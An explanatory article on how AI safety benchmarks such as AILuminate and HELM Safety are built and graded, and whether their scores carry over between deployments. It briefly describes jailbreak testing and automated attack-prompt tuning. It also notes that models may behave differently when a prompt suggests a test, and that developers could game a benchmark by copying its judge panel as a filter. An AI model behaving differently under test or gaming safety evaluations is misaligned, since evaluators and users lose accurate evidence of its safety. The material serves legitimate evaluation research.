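# Whether AI safety benchmark scores carry over between deployments, and how evaluation teams judge safety in practice

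## What a safety benchmark score says and what it leaves open

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside testers use to measure how often an AI model behaves unsafely. The models are mostly large language models, which write text in reply to text. Unsafe behaviour here ranges from help with a bomb to hate speech to reckless financial advice. The makers of a public benchmark publish it for anyone to use, though they may keep some prompts secret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field, covers two public benchmarks, HELM Safety and AILuminate, under security and safety. Organisations also run internal evaluations, which are tests, reviews and monitoring of their own systems that they usually do not publish.

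A benchmark run produces a number or a grade for one model. The model is then used in many deployment contexts, each made up of the product, its users, their language, the rules that apply and the surrounding software. Portability is the degree to which a result from one context supports the same conclusion in another.

### One prompt, from writing to grade

AILuminate is a good example because its developers document most of the steps. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the benchmark, which the nonprofit association MLCommons built for general-purpose chatbots. Version 1.0 covers twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, privacy, hate, and suicide and self-harm. The test is in American English, and each exchange is one message and one reply. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists later additions, including a benchmark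 for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) and a group working on agents, which are models that act through tools.

MLCommons hired three suppliers to write the prompts, 1,000 for each hazard and so 12,000 in the official set, which stays confidential so that developers cannot tune their models to it. The suppliers wrote for two kinds of user. One asks for the harmful thing outright, and the other knows a little about safety measures and offers a pretext, such as being a safety researcher. Neither is an expert attacker. Suppose that a supplier, working on suicide and self-harm, writes a message from someone who has stopped eating and wants to keep her family from noticing. (The example is invented, but the category does include disordered eating.)

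A written standard defines what counts as a bad answer. A reply may describe self-harm or give information about it, but it must not enable, encourage or endorse it. Tips for hiding skipped meals would therefore fail, while an account of the medical dangers would pass. On a plain reading of the rule, "I can't help with that" would also pass. Three people read each prompt and the model's reply, then mark the reply as violating or not, and the majority decides. They must apply the policy rather than their own views.

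MLCommons used these human labels to train and check other language models, and a group of those models grades the model under test, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. People review only a small share of the results. Ghosh and colleagues wanted the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so the judges also flag many harmless replies as unsafe.

The averaging is simple division:

score = violating replies ÷ all replies × 100%

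If 240 of the 12,000 replies violate the standard, the score is 2%. MLCommons then divides this by a reference score, which is the worse of the scores from the two best-performing small open models. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns the grade Very Good, between 0.5 and 1.5 earns Good, from 1.5 up to 3 earns Fair, and 3 or above earns Poor. Only the top grade, Excellent, has an absolute threshold, which is 0.1% violating replies.

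So a grade mostly reflects how other models perform. With a reference rate of 1.6%, the system that fails 2% of the time has a ratio of 1.25 and is graded Good. If better small models later bring the reference rate down to 1%, the same system is graded Fair without having changed. The overall figure also doesn't show which hazards the failures involve. The 240 bad replies could be spread evenly, 20 to a hazard, or 130 could involve suicide and self-harm, a 13% failure rate for that hazard, with ten in each of the other categories. AILuminate publishes grades by hazard for this reason, but a buyer who reads only the overall grade won't see the difference.

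Equal numbers of prompts per hazard do not match real traffic either. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, cite figures from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, in which self-harm accounts for about 0.05% of queries and sexual content for about 5.9%. The paper mainly reviews 210 safety benchmarks. Like AILuminate, 79% of them use pass/fail rates and 68% use single exchanges. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

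### The same model in two products

Users interact with a system, which is a model together with its instructions, tools, filters and interface. The same model is commonly used in many systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes itself from the "operators" who build products on Claude and from the end users who talk to those products, and Claude has to serve all three. One operator might sell an assistant for office staff, and another a chatbot for people with mental-health problems.

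| | Workplace assistant | Mental-health chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Help with documents, email and questions about the firm | Listen, support, and follow a protocol from clinicians |
| Tools | Company files, calendar, email | Memory of earlier talks, handover to a crisis line |
| Filters | Stop confidential data from leaving the firm | Pick up signs of suicide risk |
| Users | Employees, under their own names | Strangers, some in crisis, some perhaps under age |
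| Language | Office prose, mostly explicit | Slang, hints, several languages |
| Company policy | Send personal matters to human resources | Always answer a disclosure of self-harm |
| Cost of an error | A leaked file, a wrong email | A person in danger gets no help, or the wrong help |

The message about hiding skipped meals could appear in either product. In the office assistant, a short refusal that points the user to a doctor is probably tolerable. In the chatbot, the same refusal may be a failure, because it turns away a person who has just disclosed something serious. Yu and colleagues built a small trial benchmark for conversations with American teenagers about mental health, and their scoring criteria include whether the model shows empathy and understanding. A reply can score poorly on those criteria without containing anything harmful. Anthropic warns that Claude does not replace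 professional care and that the stakes can be significant when chatbots handle such conversations without safeguards.

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, gives a more everyday example. A model on its own that makes things up may invent a historical fact. In a customer-service chatbot, the same weakness can produce a refund policy the company never had, and an agent with access to the payment system could then process the wrong refund. The institute advises evaluators to access the system as users do, with the real tools, filters and memory in place, and to reproduce any scaffold, the software around a model that splits up tasks, calls the model several times or gives it tools.

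Benchmark results do not always separate the model from the system around it. Ghosh and colleagues tested some of the models through the developers' online services, where a developer can add its own safeguards. A score from such a test reflects the model together with any safeguards, so the model may be less safe when another company runs it without them. AILuminate is a general benchmark, but it makes a coarse allowance for context by letting users of the standard leave out a category of contextual hazards, currently sexual content and specialised advice, where the application makes them harmless.

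### Validity, agreement and change

A test's construct is the abstract quality it is meant to measure, such as harmfulness or bias. A test has construct validity if it actually measures that quality. Under AILuminate's rule for medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, raters check whether a reply that gives advice carries a disclaimer but ignore whether the advice is true, so a reply that recommends the wrong dose passes if it includes a disclaimer. The rule is easy to apply consistently, but it measures something narrower than safe advice.

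External validity is whether a result holds outside the conditions that produced it. For example, a model that handles single messages well may still miss distress that a user reveals gradually over an hour. A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts this as a threat to external validity in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), because real users seldom supply such cues. The network brings together government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union.

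Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different people give the same item the same label. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One, who works on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what counts as harm, and that he needed group discussions and several rounds of labelling to reach agreement. High agreement would not establish construct validity, which is whether the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Raters can agree perfectly on whether a response contains a disclaimer, even if the disclaimer doesn't make it safer.

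Conditions also change after a benchmark is released. In a distribution shift, a system receives different kinds of input than before. Another of the developers mentioned the recent wave of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy, which an older set of health prompts would not contain. In a concept shift, people's view of what is harmful or safe changes over time or from one community to the next, even if the inputs stay the same. Hate speech is the standard example, because a once harmless word can become a slur, and a stereotype that offends in one country may mean nothing in another.

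Several terms describe how teams evaluate systems internally. Red teaming means deliberately trying, by hand or with a program, to make a system behave badly in order to find its faults. Li and colleagues use the word bricolage for building a measure step by step from the data, tools and constraints at hand, rather than deriving it from a theory as a textbook approach would. This kind of work relies on situated judgement, which depends on the evaluator's knowledge of a particular setting and develops partly during the evaluation. For example, someone reading fifty replies from the mental-health chatbot may see nothing wrong with cheerful reassurance at first, then decide halfway through that it is a fault. When looking at outputs changes an evaluator's standards in this way, it is called criteria drift. It can mean that the evaluator has learned something, or only that the first twenty-five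 replies and the last twenty-five were judged by different standards.

### Three uses of a score

People want a benchmark score for different purposes, and the purposes do not ask the same of it.

One use of a benchmark score is to compare models, for instance when choosing which of four to build on. The order of the models then matters more than their exact scores. AILuminate's overcautious judges have a limited effect on the order because they inflate the reference's score as well. Ghosh and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel in the ratio, though it does so only to the extent that the judges err equally often on both systems. Close results are harder to rank, since the error band around one system's score can span more than one grade. Comparison also stops working once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that nearly every leading model does so well that the scores no longer separate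 them.

Teams also use benchmark scores to notice when a new version is worse than the old one. This requires a test they can repeat unchanged, and Singapore AISI recommends keeping a regression set, a collection of cases to rerun after release. The International Network warns that the company hosting a model may change its settings, so a drop in the score may not come from the model itself. Developers use their own material for such checks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responds more safely than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and human red teaming. That comparison would hold even if neither version were safe enough for a particular product.

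The most demanding use of a score is to decide that a system is safe enough to release. Ghosh and colleagues also offer the single overall grade to help non-experts who ask "Should I release this system?" But in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a good grade indicates that risk within the tested scope is no higher than the reference's, not that it is absent. A release decision depends on what level of risk is acceptable where the system will be used. Singapore AISI suggests that evaluators name the failures they will not accept, however rare, and compare the rest with an earlier version, a similar system or human performance. An average is poorly suited to judging the unacceptable failures. A system that just reaches Excellent, with violations on 0.1% of 12,000 prompts, has still given twelve violating replies, and the grade does not show what was in them. OpenAI's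 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in the company's own alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, says such benchmarks are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. That leaves open for which of the three uses a general score is enough, and for which someone has to test the system where people will use it. Interview studies show that practitioners already treat the uses differently, but there are three broad views on when a general score is enough in principle.

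One view is that general benchmarks measure tendencies a model keeps in every product, so a good score can inform all three uses, including release. Another is that safety is a property of a system in its setting and has to be tested there. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a NIST draft framework that would help organisations build their own evaluations of this kind. An intermediate view, close to the approach of *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), is that a score carries over to the extent that its users can state the exact claim they want to make and show that the evidence supports it.

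## The case for general safety benchmarks

Supporters of general benchmarks want all developers to use the same safety test under the same rules. If every developer writes and marks its own tests and publishes whichever results it likes, they argue, nobody outside can tell whose model is safer, or whether this year's model is safer than last year's. Speech researchers faced a similar problem forty years ago, and AI benchmarks still largely follow the solution they adopted.

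### The common-task tradition

In the 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, was paying several groups to build programs that turn speech into text. Results were hard to compare as long as each group tested on its own recordings, so DARPA gave them all a common task. The groups trained their programs on the same recordings, and the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, scored them on new ones. For Resource Management, an early collection, people read out questions about naval ships from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The usual score was the word error rate:

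word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken × 100%

A program that gets one word wrong and drops another in a ten-word sentence has an error rate of 20%. This is a crude measure, since confusing two ships counts the same as mistaking "the" for "a". But every group was scored the same way, none could pick easy recordings for itself, and DARPA could see whether error rates were falling from one round to the next. From 1987 the agency supported similar evaluations for text, the Message Understanding Conferences, in which programs extracted facts from naval messages and later from news stories.

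The benchmark developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed hope safety benchmarks will provide a score to improve on, a record of progress and a comparison across the industry. NIST also still runs common tests. In July 2026 it announced the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the first models tested will handle images as well as text, and NIST will withhold the test data from them until the evaluation.

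The analogy with speech is limited because listeners normally agree on what a speaker said, while people disagree much more about which replies are harmful. A safety benchmark therefore needs a written standard in place of the transcript, and its scores are only as good as that standard.

### Why safety might need a shared test

One of Li's interviewees thought that safety benchmarks could also hold developers accountable in a way that their own model development does not influence. A developer that sets its own test can choose questions its model handles well, even without meaning to. It has much less room to do so when someone else writes both the questions and the marking rules.

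*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Stanford's benchmark collection, argues for general safety benchmarks on the grounds that developers who reported safety results at all mostly used a narrow, idiosyncratic choice of tests. It cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which developers and other evaluators had used on state-of-the-art models by March 2024. Outside testing had not solved this problem, because the UK's AI Safety Institute had published results for five models without naming them, and nobody could corroborate the tests that outside firms had run for Anthropic and OpenAI before release. HELM Safety tested 24 named models on the same five benchmarks, which cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

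Benchmarks with an automated judge are also cheap to rerun, which matters for models that change every few months. A second run costs little more than computing time, whereas a second round of human red teaming costs roughly as much as the first. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues are mostly critical of benchmarks in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, but they acknowledge that developers see them as comparatively quick and cheap, and can run them regularly while a model is in development.

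A small company that puts a chatbot on its website probably can't build a serious safety test itself. To build the AILuminate benchmark, MLCommons considered more than 25 possible suppliers, invited six to make full proposals and hired three, who wrote 24,000 prompts. It paid two more companies to label replies. In insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), MLCommons president Peter Mattson said that companies were adding AI to their products with "no standardized way of evaluating product safety". Without a general benchmark, many of them would likely run no safety test, rather than a better one.

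Regulators, by contrast, have too many tests. If one company reports 1% harmful replies and another 3%, but they used different prompts and definitions of harm, a regulator can't conclude that the first is safer. This is why Ghosh and colleagues want their standard to give industry, academics and regulators a common language.

All these arguments depend on scores carrying over to real products to some degree. Ghosh and colleagues describe their physical and nonphysical hazards only as a minimum for all models in all regions, and expect some developers to be stricter. A common minimum is easiest to accept for requests that are dangerous almost anywhere. A model that explains how to make nerve gas to anyone who asks is a poor starting point for a tutoring app, a bank's help desk or a game. A bad score may therefore carry over better than a good one, because a model can pass the common minimum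 and still fail to meet a particular product's needs.

### AILuminate in more detail

AILuminate's developers sort its twelve hazard categories by the kind of harm:

| Group | Hazard categories |
| --- | --- |
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical | Nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, privacy |
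| Contextual | Sexual content, specialised advice |

MLCommons drew a practice set of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool as the hidden official set, which is the same size. Developers can use the practice set to find faults before the official test. Ghosh and colleagues say that a tenth of it is public and the rest is available on request, but MLCommons says on its website that all of it is public. MLCommons also keeps prompts in reserve, which it can rotate into the official set to check for overfitting, where a model does better on familiar prompts than on new ones.

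Each model on the panel of automated judges gives a probability that a reply is safe or unsafe, and the developers measure how unsure it is by the entropy of those probabilities:

H = −(p_safe × log p_safe + p_unsafe × log p_unsafe)

A judge that assigns 99% probability to one verdict has an entropy of about 0.06 (using natural logarithms), and one that is split 60 to 40 has about 0.67. MLCommons sets a threshold on the entropy to make each judge more or less cautious, then combines the verdicts by a rule. It keeps the rule and the identity of the models secret because a developer could otherwise install the same panel as a filter and earn a perfect score for a system that isn't perfectly safe.

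The panel is still the weakest part. For a draft version that adds jailbreaks, MLCommons reports that its evaluator labels 17.1% of violating replies as safe and 29.7% of safe replies as violating. If the second figure applied to every harmless reply, even a perfectly safe system would have nearly 30% of its replies flagged, so the figure more likely describes a sample with many hard cases. Either way, errors this large are a reason to trust the ranking more than the exact percentage.

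The published English grades cover models from 2024, and developers have since replaced most of them. MLCommons lists these among others:

| Grade | Systems |
| --- | --- |
| Excellent | None |
| Very Good | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 9b, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large with output moderation |
| Fair | Mistral Large without that moderation |
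| Poor | OLMo 7b |

MLCommons included OLMo as a control because it was older and its developers had done less to make it safe, and it came last. Adding output moderation, a filter on the model's replies, raised Mistral Large by one grade and did the same for the smaller Ministral 8B. A company that builds on Mistral Large without the filter is using the system that was graded Fair.

Under MLCommons's rules, a developer that advertises a grade must keep the system's instructions, weights and safety features as they were in the test. If a tested model is given a new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the developer must present it as untested. Developers also may not tune a model to refuse the benchmark's topics selectively. Violations can lead to a permanent ban. If companies followed the system prompt rule strictly, almost no customised product could claim its underlying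 model's grade, although the grade could still help a company choose that model.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the grade has other limits. The benchmark leaves out bias, as well as long conversations and the accuracy of advice. A multilingual team wrote the standard, but it followed American cultural norms and held no public comment period. The absence of skilled attackers from the test matters a good deal. In the draft jailbreak test, 35 of 39 text models received lower grades than under ordinary prompts. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps of automatic adjustment. A fixed list of prompts can't adapt to a model in this way.

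### NIST's draft guidance

A good benchmark is of limited use if every evaluator runs it differently. NIST's draft AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, addresses that problem. NIST published it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The voluntary practices have evaluators first define what they want to find out and choose benchmarks to fit, then set up and run the tests, then analyse and report the results. The draft is mainly for technical staff, but NIST also wants consistent reporting to help people who only read evaluation reports, such as procurement officers. NIST also asked the public when automated benchmarks are more or less useful than other kinds of evaluation.

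There is no sign yet of a final version of AI 800-2, and *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) still refers to draft guidelines. The international network of government evaluators already refers readers to the text, among other documents, for the particular difficulties of testing agents (NAAIMES, 2026). NIST has meanwhile moved on to evaluations of uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. It released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment in November.

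A companion publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistics and distinguishes a model's accuracy on a test's fixed questions from its expected accuracy on similar questions. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government business, the two can differ and need separate calculations. NIST illustrates its method on 22 models and three benchmarks of general ability, but the same distinction applies to safety scores. Suppose that a system violates AILuminate's standard on 2% of the 12,000 prompts. If those prompts were independent random draws from a larger pool, a 95% confidence interval for the rate over the whole pool would be about 2% plus or minus 0.25 percentage points. For a single hazard with 1,000 prompts and the same violation rate, the margin would be nearly 0.9 points. Leaving aside the judge's errors, a large shared test therefore estimates the rate on similar prompts fairly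 precisely. However, those are prompts for a general chatbot, and the calculation does not show whether the rate would be the same at a bank's help desk.

NIST's AI centre also has tests built for government use. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI, which developed it with the centre, tested about 30 leading models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. A developer testing only its own model could have found this fault but not that its competitors shared it. Scale's Max Fenkell argues that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely circulated ones. Scale has an interest in this argument because it sells evaluations to governments, but MLCommons also hides its official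 prompts to prevent overfitting.

### Benchmarks in European law

The case for a common measure is strongest where a legal duty depends on the result. Eriksson and colleagues, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discuss the role of benchmarks in several parts of the EU AI Act. Article 15(2) concerns how to measure the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select staff. They also expect benchmarks to play a part in the regulatory sandboxes covered by Article 58(2), where companies try out systems under supervision.

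In their account, benchmarks matter most for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk under Article 51(1) and Annex XIII. That decision depends on whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", so the benchmarks measure what a model can do rather than how safely it behaves, and a high score can bring its developer more obligations. A regulator would find it hard to defend such a classification if each company had used a different test.

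The Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Its first two drafts name benchmarks as a way for developers of systemic-risk models to assess risk. The final Code of July 2025 lists them among several kinds of model evaluation, including red teaming and human uplift studies. European rules thus give benchmarks an official role, but these provisions don't make a good safety score sufficient for release.

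### The reply to the charge of irrelevance

A public benchmark may be the only safety test of a product that people outside the company can criticise. They usually can't see an internal evaluation's questions, its standards or the failures it found, so they can't say what is wrong with it. Critics object that all this effort is going into tests that the people who release products don't use. The industry practitioners among Li's interviewees did describe relying on red teaming, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. Supporters can concede that an internal evaluation often fits its product better and still defend public benchmarks on these grounds.

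That criticism is already happening. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications on the faults of benchmarks, all of which were possible because the benchmarks were available to examine. NIST's draft drew comments too. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups praised the attempt to improve validity and reproducibility and asked NIST to strengthen and expand it. NIST did not plan to publish the comments, but these two are public.

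AILuminate's developers publish a list of ways their benchmark could mislead people and note which remedies they have adopted. One entry is that the prompts may not reflect the variety of real use. The developers list two remedies for this, collecting prompts from deployed systems and comparing their test prompts with prompts from a production system, and mark both as not adopted. Readers can consult the list when deciding how far to trust a grade, and critics can cite it when arguing that the benchmark is irrelevant to real use.

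AILuminate is only partly public, which weakens the reply. Outsiders can read the standard and a sample of the prompts, but they have to trust MLCommons about the official prompts and the panel of judges. MLCommons does not sell the models it grades, but it is not fully independent of the companies that do. Employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA co-authored the benchmark, and companies that sponsored the work could have their own systems included in the first results.

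## The case that safety has to be judged where a system is used

Outsiders can criticise a public benchmark, but that doesn't mean its scores describe any particular product. Some critics go further and deny that a question about safety has an answer until someone names the setting. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put this bluntly in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay they published in their newsletter in March 2024. Social scientists had made related arguments about other technologies decades earlier. Together the arguments run roughly like this:

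1. Whether a model's output does harm depends on who receives it, what they do with it and what other safeguards are in place.
2. People in different communities and organisations disagree about what counts as harm.
3. Evaluators know things about a setting that they cannot write down in full before they see the system at work there.
4. The makers of a general benchmark fix its prompts and scoring rule in advance, without any one setting in mind.
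5. So a general score leaves out part of what makes a system safe, and someone has to judge the rest where people use it.

Premise 4 is close to a definition. The first three premises are separate claims that people often treat as one. If harm depends on the setting, or if communities disagree about it, a clinic or a bank can still build a good benchmark of its own. But if the claim about evaluators' knowledge is true, that benchmark would be limited too.

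### Harm depends on the setting

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A fraudster asks a model for an email that warns an employee about a project deadline and tells her to open an attachment. The email is ordinary office correspondence, and the harmful part is the attachment, which the model isn't given. The only sure way to stop the model from helping is therefore to make it refuse to write emails. Disinformation works similarly. A model that never wrote anything false could still summarise true stories for someone who then presents them misleadingly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

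A simple inequality shows how the setting enters. Let p be the share of such requests that come from people who will do harm, H the average harm from helping one of them, and B the average benefit of helping anyone else. Refusing is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

In an invented case where H is 500 times B, if one request in 1,000 comes from a fraudster, the left side is 0.5B and the right side is about 1B, so the model should write the email. If one in 100 does, the left side rises to 5B and the model should refuse. The prompt and the reply are the same in both products. Marking the reply right or wrong in a benchmark therefore depends on an assumed value of p, whether or not the benchmark's makers have thought about it.

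Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is narrower than its title suggests, since it is mainly about misuse, which for them includes students cheating on homework. They think the argument applies less strongly to bias, toxicity and accidents, and they accept that studying models alone makes sense when the worry is that people rely on wrong legal or medical advice.

The harm from misuse often happens outside the product. A company that runs an email assistant, for example, can't see what an attachment does. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences further downstream, such as email scanners and blocklists of malicious web addresses. They also favour monitoring accounts, since a user's intent is easier to judge from hundreds of queries than from one. This argument supports defences outside the product at least as much as safety tests of the product itself.

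Local testing can reveal more when the risk is that a product will fail its own users. The mental-health chatbot described earlier is supposed to transfer people in danger to a crisis line, and only a test of the whole system can show whether it does. The company could still make that test a benchmark by collecting typical messages from its users, running them through the chatbot with its real instructions and tools, and counting how often the transfer works.

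### The portability trap

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "portability trap" for the mistake designers make when they reuse a technical solution from one social context in another without understanding that it may mislead people or do harm there. The paper is about attempts to make prediction software fair, such as tools that estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date.

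Programmers learn early to value code that works anywhere, and machine-learning tools reinforce the habit by grouping problems according to their form. Predicting who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee are all "classification", so one algorithm with one definition of fairness seems to fit all three, even though their errors do very different amounts of harm. An employer who lets a weak candidate past a résumé filter wastes an interview, whereas a court that wrongly treats a defendant as a risk may keep an innocent person in jail. Selbst and colleagues add that even two court districts can differ so much in their concerns that a system does not transfer well between them.

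The effects of a tool also depend on how people use it. Suppose a tool recommends release for 60% of defendants in each of two groups. If a judge always follows it for one group but overrules a tenth of its release recommendations for the other, she releases 60% of the first group and 54% of the second, even though the tool treated them equally. Similarly, a medical assistant's safety score doesn't reflect the difference between a hospital where nurses check its answers and one where they paste them straight into the record.

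Statisticians use domain adaptation to move a model to new data, representing a change of context as a change in the joint distribution P(x, y) of inputs x and labels y. Selbst and colleagues think this captures too little of what differs between social settings. The equivalent for a benchmark would be to reweight its hazards to match real traffic, so that self-harm made up 0.05% of the score instead of a twelfth. This would improve the benchmark for some purposes, but x and y still wouldn't include what the judge or the nurse does with the output.

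Selbst and colleagues also borrow an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers developed and that failed in West Africa. The engineers had planned for different electrical fittings, but they had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how people metered and paid for power.

Hansen and Luitse (2024) explicitly extend the trap to test scores in *The Politics of Machine-Learning Evaluation*. They want researchers to study how metrics spread between fields, for instance because a popular software framework includes them. They also take up a 2023 call by Florian Jaton and Philippe Sormani for situated accounts of AI development, which are close studies of what people do in a particular place. One of their examples is a recommender system for news sites that failed only partly because of poor predictions. The deciding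 reason against using it was the editor's duty to protect the public interest. A good accuracy score from elsewhere wouldn't have revealed that problem, though a local test with an editorial criterion might have. Hansen and Luitse offer a research agenda with illustrations, so their work doesn't show how often metrics fail to transfer.

### Disagreement about what counts as harm

A local benchmark can also accommodate different ideas of harm, although somebody has to choose among them. The developers Li and colleagues interviewed interpreted disagreement among raters differently. Some saw it as a fault to overcome, but one thought it reflected real differences between people and wanted benchmarks to cover the whole range of views. She also thought a community's expectations of a model change as its members get used to it.

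Selbst and colleagues describe similar difficulties with fairness. Firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, and a measure based only on outcomes cannot distinguish the two. Their best-known case is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed between groups, and its maker, Northpointe, replied that it was equally accurate for each group.

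Both statements can be true of one tool. In this invented example, the tool is right about 80 people in each group of 100:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People who do not | 50 | 80 |
| Reoffenders the tool misses | 5 | 12 |
| Others it wrongly flags | 15 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 30% | 10% |

A court, a legislature or the people affected have to decide which of the last two rows matters for fairness, because more arithmetic won't settle it. They may decide differently in different places.

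Once testers have made that choice, they can write it into a benchmark. A school could ask its own teachers and parents to label a tutoring app's replies, and report how they split when they disagree, not only the majority view. It would have to revise the labels as opinions changed and defend its choice of raters, since a local majority can overlook a minority's complaints as easily as a national one can. These are serious burdens, particularly for a small organisation, but testers can still write the benchmark.

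### Plans and situated action

The claim about evaluators' knowledge draws on an older dispute over how people follow instructions. Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions*, a 1985 research report for Xerox that became a book in 1987, examined people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. Many AI researchers at the time treated a plan as a hierarchy of goals and steps that a person carries out. Suchman thought a plan was more like a map, which can leave out most of the landscape because the traveller can also look around. She used the term "situated action" for her view that what people do always depends on their material and social circumstances, so a plan guides them without determining each move.

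One of Suchman's illustrations comes from a study of science lessons for eight- and nine-year-olds. The teacher had set out two identical pans of water so that pupils could try an experiment in pairs. After one child failed with one pan and another succeeded with the other, the class decided that the second pan was lucky, and eventually nobody would use the first. The instructions did not specify that the choice of pan was irrelevant. Suchman considers telling relevant details from noise part of expertise, and thinks people learn to do it case by case, however many rules they have.

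Her photocopier shows another limit of written procedure. Each screen gave the user several instructions, but the machine could detect only the effect of the last one. If the user had misread an earlier instruction, the next screen appeared anyway and seemed to confirm that everything was correct. AILuminate's disclaimer rule has a similar limit, since it can pass a reply that recommends a dangerous dose.

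A scoring rule is a plan in Suchman's sense. A clinic might tell its raters to pass "supportive" replies, but the raters still have to decide whether cheerful reassurance supports someone who has stopped eating. They may change their minds about what counts as supportive as they read, which is the criteria drift described earlier. The clinic's own benchmark has this problem as much as a general one, because the clinic also has to write its rule before seeing every kind of reply.

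Suchman's argument implies that somebody has to interpret a benchmark's rule and notice what it misses, but it doesn't show that the rule is useless, just as maps need interpretation yet people who use them usually reach their destination. The argument also leaves open how much of an evaluator's knowledge remains unwritten after she has worked with a system for a month.

### Bricolage in data science

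Some evidence on that question comes from data scientists who build measures. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen of them, eight from education and seven from healthcare, between September and December 2023. The interviews focused on target variables, which are the recorded quantities that models predict in place of things nobody can observe directly. For example, a model might predict the cost of a patient's care in place of the patient's need for it.

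In the first part of each hour-long interview, participants described a past project and how their team had chosen its target. In the second part, they imagined building a model to find students at academic risk or patients who would become seriously ill. They chose from a list the outcome they thought best to predict, saw charts of how well models predicted each outcome, and then reconsidered their choice.

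The participants mostly worked by bricolage, starting from the data they already had. Guerdan and colleagues take the term from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss and describe five strategies:

| Strategy | What the data scientist does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Piggybacking | Adopts a measure from an earlier project | A standard metric for grading essays |
| Composing | Combines several outcomes | "Work ethic" as the gap between a student's actual grades and those that test scores predict |
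| Swapping | Replaces an outcome that causes trouble | Kidney disease in place of heart disease, which was harder to predict |
| Bridging | Uses a cheap substitute and checks it against a scarce, better measure | Performance in an early lesson as a sign of reading ability |
| Refining | Adjusts a definition bit by bit | Rules for which animals count as diabetic |

The essay grader is the clearest case of a measure that worked badly in a new setting. Its developers adopted the most prominent metric in the literature, quadratic weighted kappa, and got a model that almost never awarded the top mark of six. Some students would rewrite an essay dozens of times to get a perfect score. The problem probably arose because the metric penalises an error by the square of its size. If an essay is equally likely to deserve a four or a six, predicting five gives an expected squared error of 1, while predicting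 six gives 2, so a middling guess is usually safest. The team found the problem by looking at what the model did, and switched to a metric that gave students some chance of a six.

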